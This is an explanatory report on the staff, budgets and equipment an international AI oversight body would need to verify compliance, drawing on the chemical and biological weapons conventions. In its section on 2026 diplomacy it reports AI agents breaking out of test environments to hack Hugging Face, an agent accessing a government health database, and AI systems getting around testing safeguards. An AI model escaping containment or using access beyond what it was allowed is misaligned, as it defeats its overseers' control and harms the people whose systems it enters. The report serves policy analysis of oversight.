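# The staff, money and equipment an international AI oversight body would need to verify compliance

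## What verification is and what has been proposed for AI

An international AI oversight body would be an organisation that states set up to check whether governments and companies follow agreed rules on advanced AI. As of December 2026, no international body has that power. In the autumn of 2026, several governments and some of the largest AI developers asked for such a body, or for parts of one. The idea comes from arms control, where international inspectors have visited chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades. Most of the evidence on what such work costs also comes from arms control.

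### How verification works

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is following a rule, without relying on that party's word alone. A company's safety report on its own model may well be accurate, but it isn't verified until someone outside the company examines evidence that the company could not freely shape.

Verification begins with a rule precise enough to check. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague. "Notify the body before starting any training run above 10^26 operations" comes closer, though inspectors would still need to know whether two successive runs on the same model count as one. Lawyers and engineers would have to draft such rules together and keep revising them, because a threshold that picks out the most capable models this year may pick out ordinary ones in two years.

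The next element is a declaration, a state's or company's formal report of what it holds or does, which inspectors can then check. Under the rule above, it might list each data centre, the chips inside it and the large runs those chips have carried out. Collecting declarations is cheap, because the body needs only a few analysts to read them and follow up on missing ones, plus secure storage, since a full inventory of a country's AI chips would interest thieves as well as the country's rivals.

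Gathering independent evidence is usually the expensive part of verification. The evidence can come from site visits, instruments that inspectors leave on site, satellite images, chip sales records or tests on a model. Visits take up field days (one field day is one inspector working on site for one day), and every field day requires travel, preparation and writing-up. Inspectors also need a legal right to enter and permission to examine what they came to inspect. Chemical inspectors carry sampling equipment and send samples to laboratories. The nearest AI equivalent of a laboratory would be a secured computing cluster on which the body could test a model or repeat part of its training. Such a cluster would hold some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, so protecting data would become much more expensive.

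Experienced staff then have to judge whether a mismatch between the evidence and the declaration is a clerical error, a misunderstanding or a violation, and what they could have missed. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, one of which hides a forbidden training run. Inspectors visit 20 at random each year, and those who reach the right building recognise the violation half the time. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a given inspection effort finds a violation that exists, is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% a year. A clean annual report would offer almost no reassurance, because inspectors would miss the violation nine times in ten. Doubling the visits raises the detection probability to 20%. Keeping the visits at 20 and buying equipment that lifts recognition from 50% to 90% raises it to 18%. Neither change helps inspectors find a violation at an undeclared site.

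Last, the body reports to parties that can act on its findings, such as its member states or the UN Security Council. Reporting costs little, but it requires rules on who may see the confidential parts and recipients willing to respond to a finding of noncompliance.

### Chips, training runs and data centres

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A computer adjusts them gradually as it processes text, images and other data, in a long computation called a training run. "Compute" means either the amount of computation used to train or run a model, or the chips that supply it. Developers install thousands of these specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings with a large power supply, industrial cooling and fast internal links that let the chips work as one machine.

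A rough calculation shows the scale of a large training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The run would take around 1.7 million chip-days, or about 87 days on 20,000 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment in the building. These numbers are illustrative, and leading developers now build far larger sites.

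A developer trying to avoid detection could do the same run on 1,000 chips, but it would take nearly five years. This trade-off is the main reason large training runs leave physical traces. Only a handful of firms make advanced chips, and they keep sales records. A large site needs a substation, a grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

The traces can show that a big computer is running but not much about what it is computing, since the chips used to train models can also run them to answer users' questions. A developer may also be able to split one training run across several sites. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model above takes up two terabytes, so someone could carry it out on a single pocket-sized drive. Checking compliance with a rule about chips would require quite different inspectors from checking compliance with a rule about what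 models can do.

### Three possible mandates

How much of this work a body can do depends on its mandate, that is, on what its founders allow it to do.

A support office organises meetings and collects declarations but has no power to check them. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the small office in Geneva that serves the Biological Weapons Convention, is an existing example. An AI version would need little more than administrators and a database.

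A testing body examines AI models given to it but does not inspect the places where they are built. Britain's AI Security Institute does this work at national level. Testing requires machine-learning engineers, specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, a lot of compute, and secure access to unreleased models. The results provide independent evidence about the tested model, but they do not show whether the developer has handed over its most capable model or all of its models.

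An inspection body has the right, staff and equipment to visit sites and check declarations there, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does for chemical plants. Of the three types of body, only an inspection body could send its own people to count chips or examine the records of a training run on site.

The UN's existing AI arrangements fit none of these descriptions. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes their two main parts: a scientific panel that reports on risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others meet to talk.

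### The September 2026 call for a new institution

The most direct request for a new body is a one-page statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026, a day after the Finnish president's office had posted it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries among the signatories, together with the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore are on the list. The signatories gave their reasons in the text, which appears in full in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. ("Frontier" models are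 the most advanced ones at a given time.)

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with outside evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

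Under that wording, to "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or hosting a website where national institutes post their test results. A support office could convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but somebody must first establish that it has. Unless the body can test models itself, it will learn this from the developer or a national government.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The United States and China matter most because they dominate AI development. In July, AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, had signed the founding agreement of China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance in AI.

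### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

A day later France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France reasoned that AI is a matter of international security because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. Recent events strengthened this argument. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

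The company heads wanted different things, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to asking for verification in the sense used here. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed systems for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, along with common testing standards and a notification system for serious incidents. He would begin with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said governments should be involved because the risks are "ultimately bigger than any one company", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

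Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports his argument that laboratories in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries have cooperated before in the face of a powerful technology. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He was as worried about the imbalance between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies and everyone else, as he was about the power of the systems. Xinhua does not report any of the three asking for site inspections.

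The United States rejected new international controls, with White House science adviser Michael Kratsios telling the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). President Trump had given economic and strategic reasons the day before, telling the General Assembly that the country leads China "by a lot" and will not stifle something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position, warning of "digital hegemony", calling AI a shared asset for humanity and saying that technology companies should submit to public oversight (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Fu supported shared governance in general, but his remarks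 were not an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The American position probably constrains an oversight body more than any other country's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, and international inspectors can enter a country only with its government's consent. Without American consent, a testing body could still do some of its work if companies volunteered their models, but an inspection body would have no right to visit many of the most important sites. The United States has not ruled out all cooperation, however. Borenstein and Peltz also reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, and by October the Center on International Cooperation was writing about a narrow deal between the two countries. Such notification relies on each side to report truthfully, so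 it is not verification on its own.

### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

Britain, France and Japan, absent in September, signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) refers to urgent results in verification and commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but it creates no institution. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them considerable say over who tests what. Google did not sign, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own industry body. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that their model is FINRA, through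 which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Britain's plan is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. Burnham considers this urgent because AI could begin to improve itself with little or no human direction, in ways nobody can fully understand or be sure of controlling. Only the guardrail on independent experts amounts to verification, and it could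 describe either a testing body or an inspection body. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which suggests a testing body.

### No budget and no headcount

The September call, the Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact announcement give no budget or headcount for an international body, and press accounts of the Security Council meeting report no figure from any speaker. The only large sum in these documents is British domestic money. The Prime Minister's Office cites £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million, but does not say how much of this goes to testing.

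Such silence is normal at this stage of diplomacy, when governments have not yet settled what the body would do. But it means a government could endorse "verification" in September 2026 without committing to pay for any inspectors.

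## The Biological Weapons Convention and its four-post support unit

The Biological Weapons Convention has operated without inspectors since it took effect in 1975, and since 2006 it has had a support office of two to four regular staff. It opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 member states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Members may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, and must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes.

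Whether a member is breaking the ban depends largely on its intent. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, and a weapons programme could use the same bacterium and much of the same equipment. An inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would still have to work out why it was there. AI chips raise a similar difficulty because they also have both permitted and forbidden uses.

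### Consultation and complaints

The 1972 convention gives a member that suspects a violation two options. The first is Article V, which requires members to consult one another, in pairs or as a group, to solve any problem with how the treaty is being applied. A government questioned this way has to engage, but it doesn't have to let inspectors into its laboratories.

Under Article VI, a member can ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint should include evidence, which the accusing state has to find for itself, so in practice the process favours countries with large intelligence services. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own laboratories. An AI treaty with the same rules would let the United States and China each block any inquiry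 into its own companies.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention, then ran a large secret weapons programme while a member. Still, the treaty may have done some good without verification. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on the Convention's meetings, concedes that people often call the treaty weak because it lacks an institution and formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. It is hard to know how large a part, since armies may also have lost interest in weapons that are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own side.

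### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 a special conference of the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol that would have added inspections. Under the draft, members would have declared their most relevant facilities, and a new organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

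The first objection is that visits may well miss a weapons programme. It can fit into a small undeclared building, and the equipment at a declared vaccine plant would have a legitimate civilian use, so a visit that found nothing wrong would show little. A supporter could reply that visits make it riskier to use a declared plant as cover and push a cheat towards building a separate hidden site, which takes money and people who may talk. I find this reply fairly persuasive for large programmes but weak for small ones.

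The second objection is that visits could expose secrets. A visitor who knows enough to tell what a plant is making can probably also learn something about how the company makes it. Meeting one objection makes the other harder to meet, because more thorough visits would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. Diplomats have not resolved this conflict. The chair's proposals in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) call for investigations that "carefully balance" effective verification against the protection of security information and proprietary rights, without explaining how.

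The American refusal stopped the negotiation because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Without that rule, the other states could have carried on, as several delegations wanted, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). Their inspectorate would have had no access to the world's largest biotechnology industry. It might still have been worth having, but it would have been much more limited than the one they set out to build.

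### The Implementation Support Unit

Members settled for a three-person Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in 2006, at one of the review conferences they hold about every five years. The unit sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It provides administrative support for meetings, helps members carry out the Convention at home, encourages the remaining states to join and handles the exchange of annual reports. Members later added a database of offers of and requests for assistance. None of these tasks involves checking whether members comply.

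The unit also needs a new decision at each Review Conference to continue. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, reminded delegates of this in December 2023, as recorded in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's report *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023). The 2022 conference raised the staff from three posts to four, but it approved the fourth post only for 2023 to 2027, according to the chair's 2025 draft.

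More people work at the ISU than its four regular posts suggest. A United Nations record of the preparations for the 2022 conference lists three ISU officers, matching the three posts the unit had at the time. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern for December 2025. At least one of the five was presumably paid from voluntary contributions or on loan, though the list gives no funding sources. During the negotiations that month, the intern edited the live draft on screen while delegations proposed changes to each other's amendments, and Guthrie thought the week would have gone more slowly without such careful work.

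Members pay for the regular posts through assessed contributions, meaning the share of the budget that each state is obliged to pay. The unit gets nothing from the UN's own budget. A United Nations cost estimate for 2012 gives an idea of the scale. It priced a five-post version of the unit, which members did not adopt:

| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Five staff | 1,097,000 |
| Travel | 50,000 |
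| Office space | 25,000 |
| Equipment and supplies | 8,000 |
| Programme support costs (13%) | 153,400 |
| Total | 1,333,400 |

That is about $267,000 a post. At that rate, four posts would have cost $1.07 million, or roughly $1.5 million today if prices have risen by 40% since then. This is a rough guide to the present budget, because salaries and exchange rates have also changed. The $50,000 for travel would pay for ten trips a year at an assumed $5,000 each, enough to attend some workshops. The same estimate included $263,600 for translating documents, over five times as much.

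Even these small sums have been hard to collect. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* reports that, while dues for 2016 were outstanding, new financial rules barred the UN secretariat from convening a meeting or renewing a staff contract until members had paid in advance and cleared earlier arrears. The ISU was down to two people, who spent part of their time chasing payments. The situation had improved by 2023, but BWPP (2023) quotes that year's chair telling members that a significant number had still not paid for the year and many owed money for previous years.

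The chair's 2025 draft proposes modest remedies. A state that has not met its commitments for three years in a row might receive a payment plan, and a 5% contingency would cover overruns. A reserve fund would have a target of one full year's costs, but contributions would stay voluntary.

Voluntary contributions already pay for much of the practical work. The European Union has given over €14 million since 2006, according to UNODA, mostly for training and similar support in developing countries. That averages about €700,000 a year. Canada has a C$4.5 million project running from March 2026 to March 2029. *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the project as legal help, training and outreach in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

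Members disagree about how far to rely on voluntary contributions. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance* (2025) recounts how they argued about this in August 2025 while discussing a proposed fund for international assistance. Voluntary contributions are flexible, and some funds have raised plenty, but the amounts can vary a lot from year to year. Assessed contributions give every member a stake, though they also mean that poor countries pay towards their own assistance. If an inspectorate relied on voluntary contributions, a large donor could also threaten to stop paying when inspectors took an interest in its sites.

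### The annual reports

The Convention's closest equivalent to a system of declarations is its confidence-building measures, reports that members agreed in 1986 to exchange every year. A complete report covers research centres and laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, efforts to encourage the publication of research, relevant laws, vaccine plants and any past weapons work. Reports on the previous year are due by 15 April. Since 2024, members have been able to file them on an electronic platform that also holds every report since 1987.

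The most states to report in a single year is 113, or 60% of the membership, according to the ISU. By 12 September 2025 it had already received 108 reports for that year and expected to break the record. Even at the record level, 76 members sent nothing. Some of them probably have little to declare and no staff free to fill in the forms, so a missing report is poor evidence of a violation. The chair's draft therefore proposes training and would let struggling states submit partial reports as a first step.

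Nobody has a mandate to check the reports that do arrive. The ISU collects and stores them, and another member can read one and raise a question under Article V. Suppose members asked the unit to compare each report with scientific publications, company records and satellite images, and each comparison took an analyst five working days. Checking the 113 reports would take 565 days, or about 2.6 full-time staff at 220 working days a year. Checking reports from all 189 members would take 4.3 staff, more than the unit's four regular posts. These estimates exclude organising meetings and any work outside the office.

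Unchecked reports still have some value. If a defector or a foreign intelligence service later reveals a laboratory that a government left out of its report, the omission is evidence of concealment, and the government has to explain it. A register of AI data centres could help in the same way, though the body keeping it would depend on others to find any unlisted sites.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

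If someone appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate. This power, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism, dates from the 1980s and also covers chemical weapons. It has no standing inspectorate, so UNODA would assemble a team from the roster it keeps of people and laboratories that governments have nominated.

UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 analytical laboratories on the roster as of July 2026. A UNODA team of five signed the newsletter. Far fewer experts have taken the training that began in 2022. The basic course in Johannesburg in July 2026, the seventh since then, taught 16 experts from 11 countries to plan a mission, take samples, interview witnesses and record who has handled the evidence. If the other six courses were about the same size, some 110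 people have taken it, or about one in six of the qualified experts. In May, 11 people took a course on working safely in dangerous places.

Gifts also pay for this. Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom funded the Johannesburg course, and South Africa provided help in kind. UNODA planned a pilot simulation exercise, the first of the current programme, for the week of 30 November 2026.

A roster is a cheap way to have specialists available for a rare emergency, and an AI body could copy it for serious incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had a victim, a date and a set of computer logs. A roster is much less suited to finding preparations. The Mechanism investigates alleged use, so it cannot investigate a government that secretly develops and stockpiles a biological weapon until somebody falls ill.

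### The Working Group of 2023–2026

Members returned to verification at the 2022 Review Conference, which set up a Working Group on strengthening the Convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and has 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. It works by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did.

The annual meetings that should have supervised this work have achieved very little. On 15 December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting that closed on its first day. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, as it had in the previous two years. It holds that observers should not criticise member states in official proceedings, and it had objected to comments by NATO and the European Union (CBW Events, 2024). The chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were planned to last 20 minutes but took 90, and then announced that the session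 would be purely procedural. Delegations submitted their speeches in writing instead of delivering them (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

The ISU's annual report and a report on the Convention's finances were both up for discussion that day, but members discussed neither. They have not properly discussed the budget or the unit's work at an annual meeting since 2022. Some members also insist that only a Review Conference can take decisions, which would mean waiting up to five years to add a post or change a form. Under that rule, an AI body's thresholds could go out of date several times before it was allowed to revise them.

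The Working Group made slow progress in 2025 and faster progress in 2026. In December 2025 it ran out of time at the top of page 21 of a 29-page draft, and the next version was 33 pages long. On the second day of the August 2026 session, delegates were working on the second revision of a newer draft, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The ISU circulated the seventh revision nine days later. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports the ISU's calculation that delegates had by then agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks.

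That percentage probably makes the deal look closer than it is. Agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole document, so one government can still undo all of it. The paragraphs left until last also tend to be the hardest. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions. The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate expires. Guthrie notes that final compromises tend to come only when time is short. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was also optimistic, but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

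Even if the talks succeed, inspections would still be a long way off. In the October 2025 draft, the chair proposed a second working group, devoted to compliance and verification, which would meet for perhaps 20 days a year. It would consider site visits, mandatory declarations, investigations and whether to create a dedicated organisation, and report to the Eleventh Review Conference. If the five-yearly schedule holds, that conference will be in about 2032, some 31 years after the protocol failed. By August 2026 delegates had agreed on almost all the paragraphs about what the verification talks might cover.

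The same draft would make the fourth ISU post permanent and add three more, none of them for an inspector. The seven staff would support new arrangements for international assistance and scientific advice, run databases, and train governments to write their annual reports.

### The American proposal to use AI

In September 2025 President Trump suggested a different route, telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. American officials held an event on the idea in Geneva on the day of the abortive December meeting. Guthrie thought the attendance of Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that the proposal had high-level political attention, but found many aspects of it unresolved.

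AI could do some of the desk work. A model could read every annual report since 1987 in any language, compare them with research papers, patents and satellite images, and identify laboratories that governments had left out. This would largely avoid the American worry of 2001 about secrets, since nobody would have to enter a plant. It would do less about the other worry, because a competent secret programme publishes nothing and may occupy an ordinary building. Governments would also have to trust the system. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model's analysis unless its own experts can examine the evidence.

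Software that flags suspicious laboratories would also create a lot of work for people, even if it worked well. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant laboratories in the world, five of them illicit, and that the software flags 90% of the illicit ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 105 alerts, of which four or five would be correct. If five inspectors spent five days on each alert, the follow-up would take around 2,600 inspector-days. The Convention has no inspectors, and its members have not given anyone the right to enter the laboratories.

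## The chemical weapons inspectorate and what its budget buys

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation whose inspectors have a legal right to enter civilian factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is based in The Hague and has 193 member states. It publishes its budgets, which show fairly precisely what an inspection body consists of and how it spends its money.

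OPCW members adopted the current budget on 25 November 2025. It sets total spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The preliminary figures for 2027 are €82.0 million in total and €34.2 million for verification. Assessed contributions cover about 96% of the 2026 total. At recent exchange rates, that total is about 60 times the rough estimate of $1.5 million for the biological convention's four posts.

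### Inspectors and everyone else

The draft budget from OPCW (2024) lists 471 fixed-term posts for 2025. The overall budget has hardly changed since, so the number is probably still close to that.

| Programme | Posts | 2025 cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 147 | 23.1 |
| Verification (declarations, laboratory, investigations) | 64 | 10.7 |
| International cooperation and assistance | 30 | 8.1 |
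| Support for members' meetings, including translation | 38 | 6.0 |
| External relations | 17 | 2.4 |
| Executive management, including legal advice and security | 85 | 12.2 |
| Administration | 90 | 19.5 |
| Total | 471 | 82.1 |

Only 103 of these people belong to inspection teams. Another 28 work in operations and technology support, 24 handle declarations and 13 run the laboratory. The office for confidentiality and security has 44 posts. If the founders of an AI body budgeted only for inspectors, they would leave out the kinds of work that more than three quarters of this staff do. An AI body might not need some of that work, such as helping countries prepare for chemical attacks, but any inspectorate has to pay salaries, translate documents and guard secrets.

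The OPCW normally limits staff to about seven years' service, so with 103 inspectors it has to replace roughly 15 a year. The limit brings in new people from more countries but loses experienced staff. The *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) provides for limited extensions and for rehiring former staff to keep scarce skills. An AI inspectorate would probably lose people faster, because AI companies could offer its engineers much higher pay.

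### One inspection from declaration to report

The treaty groups chemicals by the danger they pose. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses but could also help make a weapon. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are dangerous too, but industry makes them in bulk. The treaty also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, with some exceptions, because a government could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

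Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 chemical used in inks and dyes, and it is also a precursor of mustard gas. A company whose factory makes 40 tonnes of it a year reports this production to the national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. The authority then sends a declaration to The Hague. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, declarations of past production are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for the next year are due 60 days before it starts. A site making more than one tonne of thiodiglycol must declare it, and a site making more than ten tonnes is liable to inspection.

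OPCW staff meet their deadlines for evaluating declarations more reliably than governments meet theirs for filing them. *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (OPCW, 2025) reports that 68 states filed their declarations of past industrial activity on time in 2023, against a target of 76. In 2024, staff evaluated 99.8% of industry declarations and related notices within 30 days of receiving them.

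OPCW staff next decide which sites to visit. For Schedule 2 sites, they give most weight to risk, including what earlier inspectors found. For Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants, they draw at random, with weights based on geography and each plant's features. The treaty caps the number of visits to these lower-risk sites that a country must accept in a year at three plus 5% of its declared sites, or at 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight visits, while one with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2% of its sites. Under a similar cap in an AI treaty, the countries with the most data centres would have the smallest share of them inspected.

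The host government receives at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site, and at least 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or an ordinary plant. A cheat could hide a few drums in that time, but could hardly rebuild a production line and forge a year of accounts. Deleting the records of an AI training run, however, could take minutes. A small team flies in with its own instruments, which local officials may examine at the airport before escorting the inspectors to the factory. Managers there give a briefing of up to three hours.

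The team can stay at a Schedule 2 site for up to 96 hours. It compares the declaration with production logs, purchases, stocks and shipments, then walks through the plant to see whether the equipment fits the declared process. If the factory has bought enough raw material for 80 tonnes of thiodiglycol but declared making only 40, managers have to explain the difference. The inspectors also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

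Inspectors take samples on only a minority of industry visits. Plant staff usually draw the sample while the team watches. The inspectors then run it through a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies each compound from the masses of its fragments. Software compares the results with the OPCW's library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. The team can set it to display only matches, so that inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. This eases the conflict between thorough inspection and commercial secrecy that troubled the biological weapons talks, and it works because chemists can specify in advance what they're looking for.

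Before leaving, the team gives the host government its preliminary findings. The final report is due within ten days, and the government can attach comments. Inspection teams and headquarters staff met the ten-day limit for 85% of industry inspections in 2022 and for all of them in 2024, after managers began tracking deadlines weekly. If a question remains open, the OPCW asks the government to clarify it and can take the matter to its Executive Council of 41 member states.

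### The laboratory and its partners

The OPCW's own laboratory has 13 staff, who maintain the reference library, train inspectors and organise tests of other laboratories. It does not analyse every suspicious sample. Since May 2023 it has had a new building near The Hague, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which cost about €34 million. Most of the money came from voluntary contributions.

The OPCW relies on designated laboratories to analyze samples that leave an inspection site. These are a few dozen national institutions that have passed its proficiency tests, and they must keep passing to retain their status. In each test, a laboratory has to identify the relevant chemicals in samples without being told what they contain. The OPCW ran four tests in 2024, including its first trial test for toxins of biological origin. In a real case, the OPCW divides the sample and sends portions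 to at least two laboratories, so no government has to rely on a single foreign institution's analysis.

The arrangement is cheap for the OPCW because governments pay for most of the buildings, instruments and chemists. The draft 2025 budget put just €313,000 into a special fund for designated laboratories and laboratory equipment. AI security institutes could do similar work if an international body tested them with models whose hidden faults it already knew. But national governments would then bear the costs, and countries without a suitable institute would have to trust those that had one.

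### What an inspection costs

The €33.2 million for verification in 2026 works out to about €158,000 for each of the 210 planned industry inspections. For 2027, €34.2 million and 241 inspections work out to about €142,000 each. Both figures overstate the cost of an inspection because the same money also pays for the laboratory, processing declarations, investigating chemical attacks in Syria and staying ready for emergencies.

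The budget also pays for inspections related to chemical weapons. There were 29 in 2024, including 14 at sites with abandoned chemical weapons and six for old ones. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in July 2023, but inspectors still deal with recovered munitions and revisit former weapons plants that now have civilian uses.

Different choices about what to count produce very different answers:

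| Money counted | Inspections counted | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Extra verification money in 2027 | 31 extra industry inspections | €31,000 |
| Inspections programme in 2024 | 229 inspections of all kinds | €97,000 |
| Verification chapter in 2027 | 241 industry inspections | €142,000 |
| Verification chapter in 2026 | 210 industry inspections | €158,000 |
| Whole budget in 2026 | 210 industry inspections | €395,000 |

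The lowest figure shows roughly what one more visit costs an existing organisation. Even that may be too high, since part of the 2027 increase presumably covers higher pay. If higher pay and prices account for 2% of the verification budget, only about €300,000 is left for the 31 extra visits, or less than €10,000 each. The highest figure is more useful for planning a new body, which has to pay for its headquarters, lawyers and computer systems before inspections can begin.

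Time on site is a small part of the expense. If four inspectors made every visit and stayed one day at each Schedule 3 site or ordinary plant and four days at each Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 site, the 200 industry inspections in 2024 would have taken 1,520 inspector-days on site, or about 15 for each of the 103 inspectors. Inspectors spend the rest of the year travelling, preparing, writing reports, training, carrying out weapons-related missions and being available at short notice. In 2024 every relevant inspector was fully certified for emergency operations such as challenge inspections, up from 82% the year before.

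### How many sites inspectors reach

About 5,000 industrial sites are subject to routine inspection, judging by the OPCW's recent annual reports. With 210 visits a year, inspectors would cover 4.2% of the sites annually and reach each one about once every 24 years on average. With 241 visits, they would cover 4.8% and reach each one about once every 21 years.

Inspection rates deliberately differ by type of site. In 2024 inspectors made 11 visits to Schedule 1 facilities, of which the world has fewer than 30. They made 49 visits to Schedule 2 sites, ten to Schedule 3 sites and 130 to ordinary plants. About 4,300 ordinary plants are liable to inspection, so inspectors reach about 3% of them a year. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, because few ordinary plants would be useful to a weapons programme. But a government that misused one would run only a modest risk of being caught.

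Coverage may also decline without a budget cut. The medium-term plan forecasts that the chemical industry will keep growing and adopting new technologies, which will require inspectors to understand a wider range of production processes. If the number of sites grew by 2% a year, inspectors would need to make about 22% more visits after ten years to keep the same coverage. The OPCW intends to help members carry out a comprehensive review of industry verification.

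### Building the inspectorate before 1997

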